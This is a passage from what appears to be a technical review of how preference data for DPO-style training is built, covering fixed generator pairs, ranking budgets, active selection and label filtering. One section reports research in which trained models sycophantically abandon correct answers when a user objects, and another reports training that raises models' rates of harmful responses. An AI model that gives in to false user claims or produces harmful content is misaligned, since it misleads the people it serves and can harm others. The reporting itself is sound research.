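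The formula also predicts that the policy will exaggerate differences between the generators. Suppose headings are the only difference. The odds of a heading are 9 to 1 under *C* and 1 to 4 under *R*, a ratio of 36. If the reference model uses headings half the time, the best policy at a β of 1 uses them 97% of the time, more than either generator. At a β of 0.1, it practically always does. Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, but it moves the policy in this direction.

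Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such an exaggeration in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, starting with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 headings | none | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
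| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

After training on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Geng and colleagues present this as a positive result, because the model learned to use more headings from examples that contained fewer than it already produced. It is equally good evidence that DPO can exaggerate a small difference in style.

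### The case for fixed pairs

The delta learning hypothesis is that a policy can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes and imitating it would be useless or harmful. If this is right, developers don't need strong generators or a judge. They can take two models from the same family and label the larger one's response as chosen.

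Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. Models with up to 72 billion parameters generated the responses in its original preference data, and GPT-4o judged them. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this data with about 265,000 pairs from two small models. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
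|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model itself averages only 57.5. Data from the same pair of generators raised a 7B OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 with its own judged data.

In one check, they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, and it agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Reversing a fifth of the labels makes every cue to which model wrote a response less useful for predicting the label. If the reversals are unrelated to headings, the 85% accuracy in the example falls to 71%. Yet the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, slightly less than the one trained on size-based labels, so the shortcut seems to have done little harm in this case.

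Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models widened, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or the 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. The probabilities of both responses fell during those runs, and they suspect that this does more harm when even the rejected response is much better than what the policy writes.

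They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier with two weaker classifiers as teachers. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label over the worse teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel and nothing changes. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

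where θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub> are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. Because the better teacher lies closer to the truth, this direction points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, randomly drawn errors are almost unrelated to the student's own, so at first they do little damage. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

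The proof requires training to stop in time, and the guaranteed benefit can be very small. With typical teachers in this example, stopping at the best point raises the student from 80% to about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student falls to 57%, worse than either teacher, because the direction of each step never changes and the teachers' errors eventually dominate. The model is too simple to predict how much a language model will gain, but it shows how training on a fixed pair can improve the student at first and later make it worse.

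### The case against fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues started with the judged dataset for OLMo2-1B, which has responses from many models. They kept its queries but replaced the responses with ones from fixed pairs of models, trying five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows how many points each kind of data added to a model's average benchmark score. The two pools without a judge came later and are described below.

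| Trained model | Judged, many generators | Fixed pairs, average | Seven generators, no judge | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

For OLMo2-1B, the best of the five pairs added only 0.67 points. The judged data added 7.8 points on instruction following and 6.3 on school mathematics.

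The training logs are consistent with a shortcut. With fixed pairs, the policy's implicit rewards matched the labels about 27 percentage points more often than with the judged data, although its benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues argue that the quality difference was the same in both datasets, so something else must have made the fixed pairs easier to rank. But they replaced the responses, which may have widened the quality difference, and that would also make the pairs easier to rank.

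Length is the most obvious cue. The chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the judged data, about 82% with Qwen3 generators and 87% with Gemma 2 generators. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the figure was only 44% to 48% for the OLMo 2 pairs, and training on them still added only 0.4 points on average across the five trained models, compared with 0.2 for the other pairs and 3.0 for the judged data. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at style in the responses to school mathematics problems. They recorded 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. For an OLMo 2 pair, the classifier gave a random chosen response a higher score than a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, picked as an extreme case, it did so every time. They report no such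 figure for the judged data, so it is unclear how much harder it is to separate those responses by style.

Training on the fixed pairs at the highest learning rate used for the judged data often damaged the policy badly, so Curci and colleagues tried rates up to a hundred times lower. The lower rates made the comparison fairer, but they may also explain why so many of the fixed-pair results are close to zero, since a policy hardly changes at the lowest rates.

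### Why a varied pool weakens the cue

When the generators vary from query to query, the accuracy of a feature depends on the average gap:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\Big|\,\text{average of }(p_c-p_r)\text{ over all pairs}\,\Big|$$

Gaps with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a judge compares the same two generators on every query, and the one that uses headings more often wins 60% of the time. If headings don't affect which response wins, the average gap is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.14, and the accuracy falls from 85% to 57%. This cancellation depends on the winner varying across queries, which can happen even with two generators.

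The cue vanishes completely only if the judge decides on quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality across the generators. The second condition often fails. If stronger models tend to write longer responses, longer responses will win more often in a pool of any size, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge. UltraFeedback draws its generators at random, which avoids a fixed pair but doesn't prevent this problem.

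Using several rejected responses per query could weaken the cue further. If A's generator uses headings in 90% of responses and the generators of B, C and D use them in 80%, 50% and 20%, the average gap over the three pairs is 0.4. The cue's accuracy is then 70%, compared with 85% for A and D alone. Curci and colleagues did not test this because they trained only on single pairs.

They did test whether variety helps without a judge. For the nine-generator pool in the table, they sorted models into strong, middling and weak by benchmark score and always labelled the response from the stronger group as chosen. Responses from the middling models were chosen as often as they were rejected, so their style favours neither label. Those from the strong models were always chosen and those from the weak ones always rejected, so the chosen and rejected responses still differ in style by about two thirds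 of the gap between those two groups. If the strong models used headings 90% of the time on average and the weak ones 20%, headings would still predict the label 73% of the time.

The nine-generator pool did better than the average fixed pair for three of the four models. But most of these nine generators were not in the fixed pairs, and they differ more in ability, so the gain may not come from variety. The seven-generator pool is a cleaner test because it mixes the same models as the fixed pairs. It raised the gain, averaged across the four models, from 0.4 to 0.65 points, compared with 2.5 for the judged data. Variety alone therefore explains little of the difference between fixed pairs and judged data in these experiments.

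### Habits that no single response shows

A policy can also pick up a trait that is not visible in the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer a factual question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. In tests with 1,000 questions and 11 different objections, the 7B Olmo 3 chat model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

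Nearly half of that model's preference data consists of fixed pairs that favor Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the trained model's rate of giving in rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 more policies with other pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio of the two generators' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained policies gave in. This fits the formula for fixed pairs, in which the implied reward is also the logarithm of a ratio.

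The responses seem harmless. A search of the whole dataset found 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. When only one of two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen in 10.6% of cases, so the labels mostly discourage this kind of agreement. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a tracing method linked most closely to the behavior did not reduce it, while 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the fixed-pair data were enough to produce the full effect. The signal is apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset, so filtering out bad examples won't remove it.

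Six alternative losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO, which suggests that the contrast between the generators causes most of DPO's increase.

Training on only the judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised the rate of giving in, but by less than half of the full increase. Blank and colleagues suggest it rose at all because larger models give in more often and also win more comparisons, a link between quality and habit that a varied pool can't remove. Tülu 3's original judged data slightly lowered the rate, but when they replaced its responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled.

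### Harmful responses

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of data for safety training. The researchers trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety-related queries. In one version, the policy wrote all the responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In another, the reward model picked the best and the worst from the responses of 11 models. In a third, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, and no judge compared them. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests to which the trained model gave a response that GPT-4o rated fully harmful.

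| Trained model | Policy's own responses | Pool of 11 models | GPT-4o as chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o's responses clearly gave the worst results. The advantage of the policy's own responses over the pool is less certain. With only 100 requests, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B has a standard error of about 0.06, and Qwen2-7B's difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder, keyword-based measure, on which the pool does at least as well as the policy's own responses for all six models.

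They attribute this to a shortcut, because with GPT-4o's responses the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. They could not find the cue. In a similar dataset with human-chosen responses, the harmful-response rate was 0.51. It was 0.49 after matching the lengths of the responses, 0.60 after removing formatting, and 0.53 after matching how relevant the responses were.

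Mislabelled pairs could be another reason. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the policy's. The policies had already been through some safety training, so some of the rejected responses were probably appropriate refusals, and DPO would have made such refusals less likely.

On general queries, the source of the data made almost no difference to average scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.58 on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning with all three kinds of data. Mistral-7B v0.3's average also changed little, but training it on GPT-4o's responses instead of its own lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.43 to 0.37 and raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.39 to 0.50.

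### Responses from the policy itself

The generator shortcut disappears if both responses in a pair are on-policy, meaning the policy wrote them itself. The two rates in the formula are then equal, and only the judge's choice separates chosen from rejected. The policy will still learn to write long answers if the judge favors them.

Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses within a pair has a different effect. Suppose a strong model wrote the chosen responses in advance, and the policy writes new rejected ones throughout training. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning. If β is small, the implicit rewards stay near zero and every pair has a weight of about one half. The average downward push is then proportional to

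$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of responses sampled from the policy has no effect on average. Training then only raises the probability of the chosen responses and pulls the policy weakly towards the reference model. When Pan and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 model this way, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. In the GPT-4o version of the safety experiment, DPO would have started in much the same way, by imitating GPT-4o. But those rejected responses were all generated in a single round, so the effects of lowering their probabilities would have stopped cancelling out as the policy changed.

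A small share of on-policy responses may still be useful. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of an off-policy dataset with pairs that had on-policy rejected responses, and the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. When the chosen responses were poor, replacing 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. In the dataset with better chosen responses, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

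One study's main finding is that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The study used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback query from best to worst, and averaged three training runs for each combination.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
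| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses stayed the same.

### Why the results differ

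Geng et al. and Curci et al. reach opposite conclusions about fixed pairs, and their choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement. Both tested school mathematics and instruction following. On each, the best fixed pair raised the Tülu 3 model's score by more than 7 points, while the average pair changed OLMo2-1B's score by half a point or less.

The policies may explain part of the conflict. Geng and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Apart from OLMo2-1B, the models in the other experiments were finished chat models, some of which had little left to gain from any data. The pairs also differed. In the successful Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones on average, so training did not generally push the policy toward longer answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that some rejected responses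 were long because a small model had repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A policy can safely learn to avoid such repetition. Curci and colleagues, however, removed all responses that had been cut off. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time.

Pan and colleagues believe that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what the policy can learn. But Geng and colleagues, starting from the same model, used chosen responses from a 3B model that scores 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Their policy reached 36.1%, almost the same as the best result in the table above. In theory, the ceiling exists if β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, because the best policy then exactly copies the chosen responses' generator. With a smaller β or a weaker model writing the rejected responses, the policy can surpass the model that wrote the chosen ones. In both papers' experiments,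 very weak chosen responses limit the gain. Geng and colleagues find that the benefit of better ones fades once they are about as good as the policy's own, while Pan and colleagues find that it continues.

The safety results are easier to reconcile with those of Curci and colleagues. In both, judging a pool of responses works better than a fixed rule about which model's response is chosen. General scores barely moved in the safety study because its benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. Curci and colleagues found their largest differences in tasks that require writing, such as following detailed instructions.

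The same training can also improve a model's general scores while making it less safe. The 3B-over-1.5B pair that raised the Tülu 3 model's general average by 6.2 points lowered its average on six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5. The original judged data lowered it to 87.3. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to be less safe from the pair because the 3B model is easier to persuade to give harmful responses than the 1.5B model. That can't be the only reason, since the Llama pair also lowered the safety average, to 89.3, although its larger model is harder to persuade than its smaller one.

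## How should a small ranking budget be spent?

A developer who can pay for 6,000 comparisons could compare one pair of responses for each of 6,000 queries, or all six pairs of four responses for each of 1,000 queries. If every comparison costs the same, one pair per query is the better plan, because the six pairs in a ranking share the same four responses and the policy trains on only a sixth as many queries. If the developer is mainly paying for the judge's reading time, rankings of four are better value. Choosing the right responses to compare can matter more than choosing between these plans.

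### What a ranking of four is worth

As Yao, He and Gastpar point out, a comparison carries at most one bit of information. Six separate comparisons can turn out in 64 ways and carry up to 6 bits. A ranking of four responses also gives six comparisons, but some of their results imply others, so it can turn out in only 24 ways and carries up to log<sub>2</sub> 24, or about 4.6, bits.

Bits only give an upper limit. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, calculated how precisely rankings can determine the rewards of a set of items under the Plackett-Luce model. If the items are equally good, their formula implies that one ranking of *K* responses is worth this many independent comparisons:

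$$2\Big(K-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{j}\Big)$$

The last column of the table uses the average text lengths in HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons | Characters to read per independent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 1,500 |
| 16 | 120 | 25.2 | 1,200 |

The 1,000 rankings of four therefore carry about as much information as 3,800 independent comparisons, not 6,000. But they require reading only 9.4 million characters, against 36 million for the 6,000 pairs. A judge who reads 36 million characters could rank four responses to each of about 3,800 queries, which would be equivalent to about 14,700 independent comparisons. This would provide 2.4 times as much information as the single pairs, but cover 37% fewer queries.

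Each response added to a ranking saves less reading than the one before, and makes the ranking harder to do well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice from decision research to ask people about no more than seven options at a time.

Overlap also affects how to train on a ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn the right rewards from either the full-ranking likelihood or separate pairs, the method InstructGPT used. With enough data, the full-ranking likelihood gives more precise estimates, provided the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model. For separate pairs, Hajek and colleagues weight each pair from a ranking of *K* responses by 1/(*K* − 1), so a ranking of four counts as much as two single pairs and a ranking of nine as much as 4.5. This weighting falls between averaging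 a ranking's pairs and adding them up.

### What links one query to another

Hajek and colleagues had in mind items, such as films, that many users rank. If the films fall into two groups and no user has ranked films from both, no method can determine how the rewards of one group relate to those of the other. Preference data for language models is an extreme case. Judges never compare a response to one query with a response to another, so 6,000 pairs form 6,000 unconnected groups. A model can learn from them only if the queries have something in common.

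One way to link rankings from different queries is by which generator wrote each response, but this only helps show which generator is better on average, not which response to a new query is better.

Reward models use features to link comparisons across queries. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a language model turns each query and response into a list of *d* numbers, φ(*x*, *y*), and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same weights for every query. Each comparison gives information about the weights through the difference φ(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − φ(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>). If the two responses in every pair have the same tone, the comparisons cannot show how much tone matters, however many are collected.

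The best argument for covering more queries is that comparisons within a ranking are partly redundant. Four responses have six pairwise differences, but only three are independent, since the difference between A and D is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and D. The 1,000 rankings therefore provide at most 3,000 independent differences, while the 6,000 pairs can provide 6,000. With equal reading time, however, the 3,800 rankings provide up to 11,500.

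Zhu and colleagues also show that more comparisons don't make up for poor coverage. They construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward remains clearly worse than the best policy, no matter how much data they add. Discounting the estimated reward of responses that the data barely cover solves the problem.

All these results are about estimating rewards from fixed features. DPO changes the whole language model, so these results are only a rough guide to how well a policy will do.

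### Close pairs or clear ones?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between responses with a given difference in features is most informative when they are almost equally good, because the result is then hardest to predict. The information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 for equal rewards, 0.10 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore recommends asking judges about near-ties. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest picking the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons.

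Both rules are meant for measuring rewards. Near-ties are much less useful as DPO training pairs, as the earlier translation experiments found. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested this more systematically. The researchers sampled 200 responses to each query from the policy and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those with reward-model scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or 84 policies in total.

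They repeated part of the experiment for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per query. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Rejected response | Best response chosen | Response 2 deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
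| 2 deviations above | 28.4 | none |

Pairs of responses with similar scores gave the worst results. Using the very worst response also hurt, but less. Replacing it with a response about two standard deviations below the mean, which is roughly the ninth worst of 400 if scores are normally distributed, raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points.

Best-against-worst pairs stop improving as the number of responses grows. With 5, 20, 60 and 400 responses per query, they gave win rates of 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0%. The paper's explanation is that the gap between the best and worst scores widens in proportion to √(2 log *n*) for *n* responses, until the DPO loss is almost zero and the policy overfits to outliers. The training loss was lowest for these pairs, as this predicts. But the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing it made the result worse when the worst response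 was still the rejected one and the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean instead of the best. The DPO loss is also computed from implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. Perhaps the worst of several hundred responses is often broken text, which the policy can learn to avoid without learning much about quality.

The paper recommends using a rejected response that scores about two standard deviations below the mean. The evidence for exactly two is weak. When the chosen response was the best one, any rejected response between two deviations below the mean and the mean gave nearly the same result. The paper's practical version of the rule uses the worst of five random responses as the rejected one, which is on average only 1.2 deviations below the mean if scores are normally distributed.

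Each query contributed one training pair throughout, so the gain came from choosing a better pair. Extra scores helped only with that choice, and they did harm when the rule was to pair the best response with the worst. Using 400 responses per query instead of 5 meant 80 times as much scoring. It raised the win rate by 3.9 points over the paper's own best-against-worst run, but by only 0.9 points over the DPO result that Meng and colleagues had published for five responses.

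Developers with sparse data can safely keep pairing the best response with the worst, because in a group of four, no score can be more than 1.5 standard deviations below the group's mean. Response D, which scored 4, is 1.3 standard deviations below.

### Choosing pairs as the judging proceeds

Active selection uses the judgements collected so far to decide what to ask the judge next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to preference data. Thirty open models from 12 families answer each query. A reward model with several small output networks estimates each response's reward as the average of the networks' outputs, and the uncertainty as their standard deviation. The system picks two responses per query, and a large language model judges which is better. After each batch of queries, the system retrains the reward model on all the judgements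 so far.

Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules for picking the two responses. Suppose the estimated rewards are 2.0 for A and −1.0 for D, both accurate to within 0.2, and 1.0 for a new response E, accurate only to within 2.5. An older rule called InfoMax picks the comparison whose result is hardest to predict, which is A against E. The team's own rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest gap. It compares the top of one response's range with the bottom of the other's:

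| Pair | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|
| A over D | 2.2 − (−1.2) = 3.4 |
| A over E | 2.2 − (−1.5) = 3.7 |
| E over D | 3.5 − (−1.2) = 4.7 |

DeltaUCB therefore compares E with D. If E turns out to be good, the pair is a clear training example. The team's second rule, double reverse Thompson sampling, draws a random reward for each response from that response's range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and pairs the first pick with the response that has the lowest draw.

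Both new rules favor pairs with large gaps. Averaged over four sets of queries, they did better than random pairs, the UltraFeedback method and the older active rules, both for policies trained with DPO and for reward models. The policy tests covered school mathematics, instruction following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The system matched or beat the fixed methods with as little as one sixth of the judged data. Always preferring Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's needs no judge, but it worked well only for DPO.

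The success with reward models is surprising because the theory of near-ties was meant to apply to them. The theory assumes that a judge makes random errors on close pairs, but a language model may instead judge such pairs by length or style.

In the main comparison, every rule used the same queries and differed only in which pairs it picked, so the gain came from better labels rather than a larger number of them. The method reduces judging but not generation, because all 30 models still answer every query and the system discards 28 of the responses. It therefore makes most sense when the judges are expensive specialists. Choosing pairs with large gaps may also repeatedly match strong generators with weak ones, which would let the policy learn the generators' style instead of quality.

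*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found little benefit from active selection when the policy writes its own responses. The paper tested one method on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method picks the queries with the most varied responses, measured by the policy's own probabilities, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a strong reward model as judge, active and random selection both gave win rates of about 50% to 60% over the starting model, with no significant difference between them. Each round of active selection took about 20 times as long as a round of random selection.

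Active selection prevented some failures. With two of the judges, a Gemma model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 and 12.4 points after training on randomly selected pairs, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score changed by less than half a point.

The two papers probably disagree because their pools of responses differ. A pool from thirty generators of varying ability contains many useless comparisons to avoid, while responses from a single policy resemble each other. The method Oh and colleagues tested also relies on implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start of training and later reflect what the policy has already learned rather than the judge's preferences.

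### Automatic labels for unranked responses

A developer who has used up the ranking budget can have a reward model or a language model judge unranked responses, either to complete partly ranked groups or to add new queries. If the reward model was trained only on the developer's own 6,000 comparisons, its labels apply the information in those comparisons to more text but add no new human judgement.

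More labels can make up for random errors in automatic labels. If a label is right with probability *a*, the average push in the right direction is 2*a* − 1 times what it would be with perfect labels. For close pairs, it takes 1/(2*a* − 1)² such labels to match the information in one perfect label. That is 1.6 labels at 90% accuracy, 2.8 at 80% and 6.3 at 70%. Automatic labels are cheap, so a developer can often afford enough of them.

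A judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, don't average out, so it is worth keeping part of the human budget to test the judge. With 500 human comparisons, a developer can estimate the judge's rate of agreement with people to within about four percentage points, and can separately check the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check existing labels in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. If each were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²).

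Under the same assumptions, keeping only the pairs they agree on would raise label accuracy from 85% to 97%. By the formula above, the filtered dataset would carry about a third more information than the full one, despite being a quarter smaller. But if both sides favor long answers, the filter will keep the mistakes they share.

### Filtering five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. A language model rated the quality and difficulty of each query. The first version kept a pair only if the query was good and not very easy, and the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a fairly high score. The team later added pairs in two steps. The table compares UltraMix with the Tülu 3 data, the best of the original datasets, for two policies. Scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

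| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 data | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information requests and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first version did slightly better than the Tülu 3 data with 37% fewer pairs, which suggests that better labels can make up for having fewer pairs. But most of the final gain came from adding pairs back (1.9 of 2.1 points for Llama and 1.6 of 2.5 for Qwen). The reward model also agreed with the labels on the added mathematics and code pairs, so the improvement depended on both more data and reliable labels.

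The size of the gain is uncertain because the team chose what to add after seeing where the first version did badly on the same benchmarks. Also, the last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the dataset, raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, which may be partly luck. Still, the final version beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models the team tested, including two on which the first version had lost.

### Keeping only responses that several judges agree on

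Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered much more strictly in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. A Mistral 7B chat model wrote 54,236 responses, four to each of 13,559 queries. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could lower the scores by up to 0.15.

A response counted as desirable if all three of its scores were at least 7, and as undesirable if all three were at most 4. In both cases, the scores also had to be close together. Only 1,871 responses (3.45%) met these criteria. The team trained the policy on them with KTO, which doesn't require paired responses. The results are averages over four runs.

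| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary KTO data | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
| Random selection | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| Filter without the closeness rule | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

Training on the filtered responses clearly beat training on a random selection of the same size. It also beat training on all 54,236 responses, which gave an MT-Bench score of 7.05. It improved on the untrained model by only 0.09 points on MT-Bench but by 4.6 on IFEval. On a Llama 3.1 model, the same procedure lowered the MT-Bench score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80. Mistral's score on the mathematics part of MT-Bench also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness judge penalised long derivations.

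Dropping the closeness rule more than doubled the number of responses that passed, which is hard to explain. The rule requires a variance below 2.5, but three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance of at most 3, so it should exclude only extreme cases such as 7, 7 and 10. The search for flaws also had a surprisingly large effect. It removed only 172 of 2,043 responses but apparently raised the MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 7.50.

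The three judges are also not fully independent, because they are copies of one model given different questions. The filter therefore selects responses that this model rates as good or bad in every respect, and an error that the copies share would pass through. Replacing the judges with a Llama or GPT model changed more than a quarter of the selected responses but barely changed the scores, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model family's ratings.

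The gain came from better labels, but the procedure needed many more judgements than it kept. Each response received three scores and a check for flaws, so the system made about 217,000 judgements, or 116 for every response it used. Generation, judging and training took 13.8 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs, of which training took 0.6 hours.
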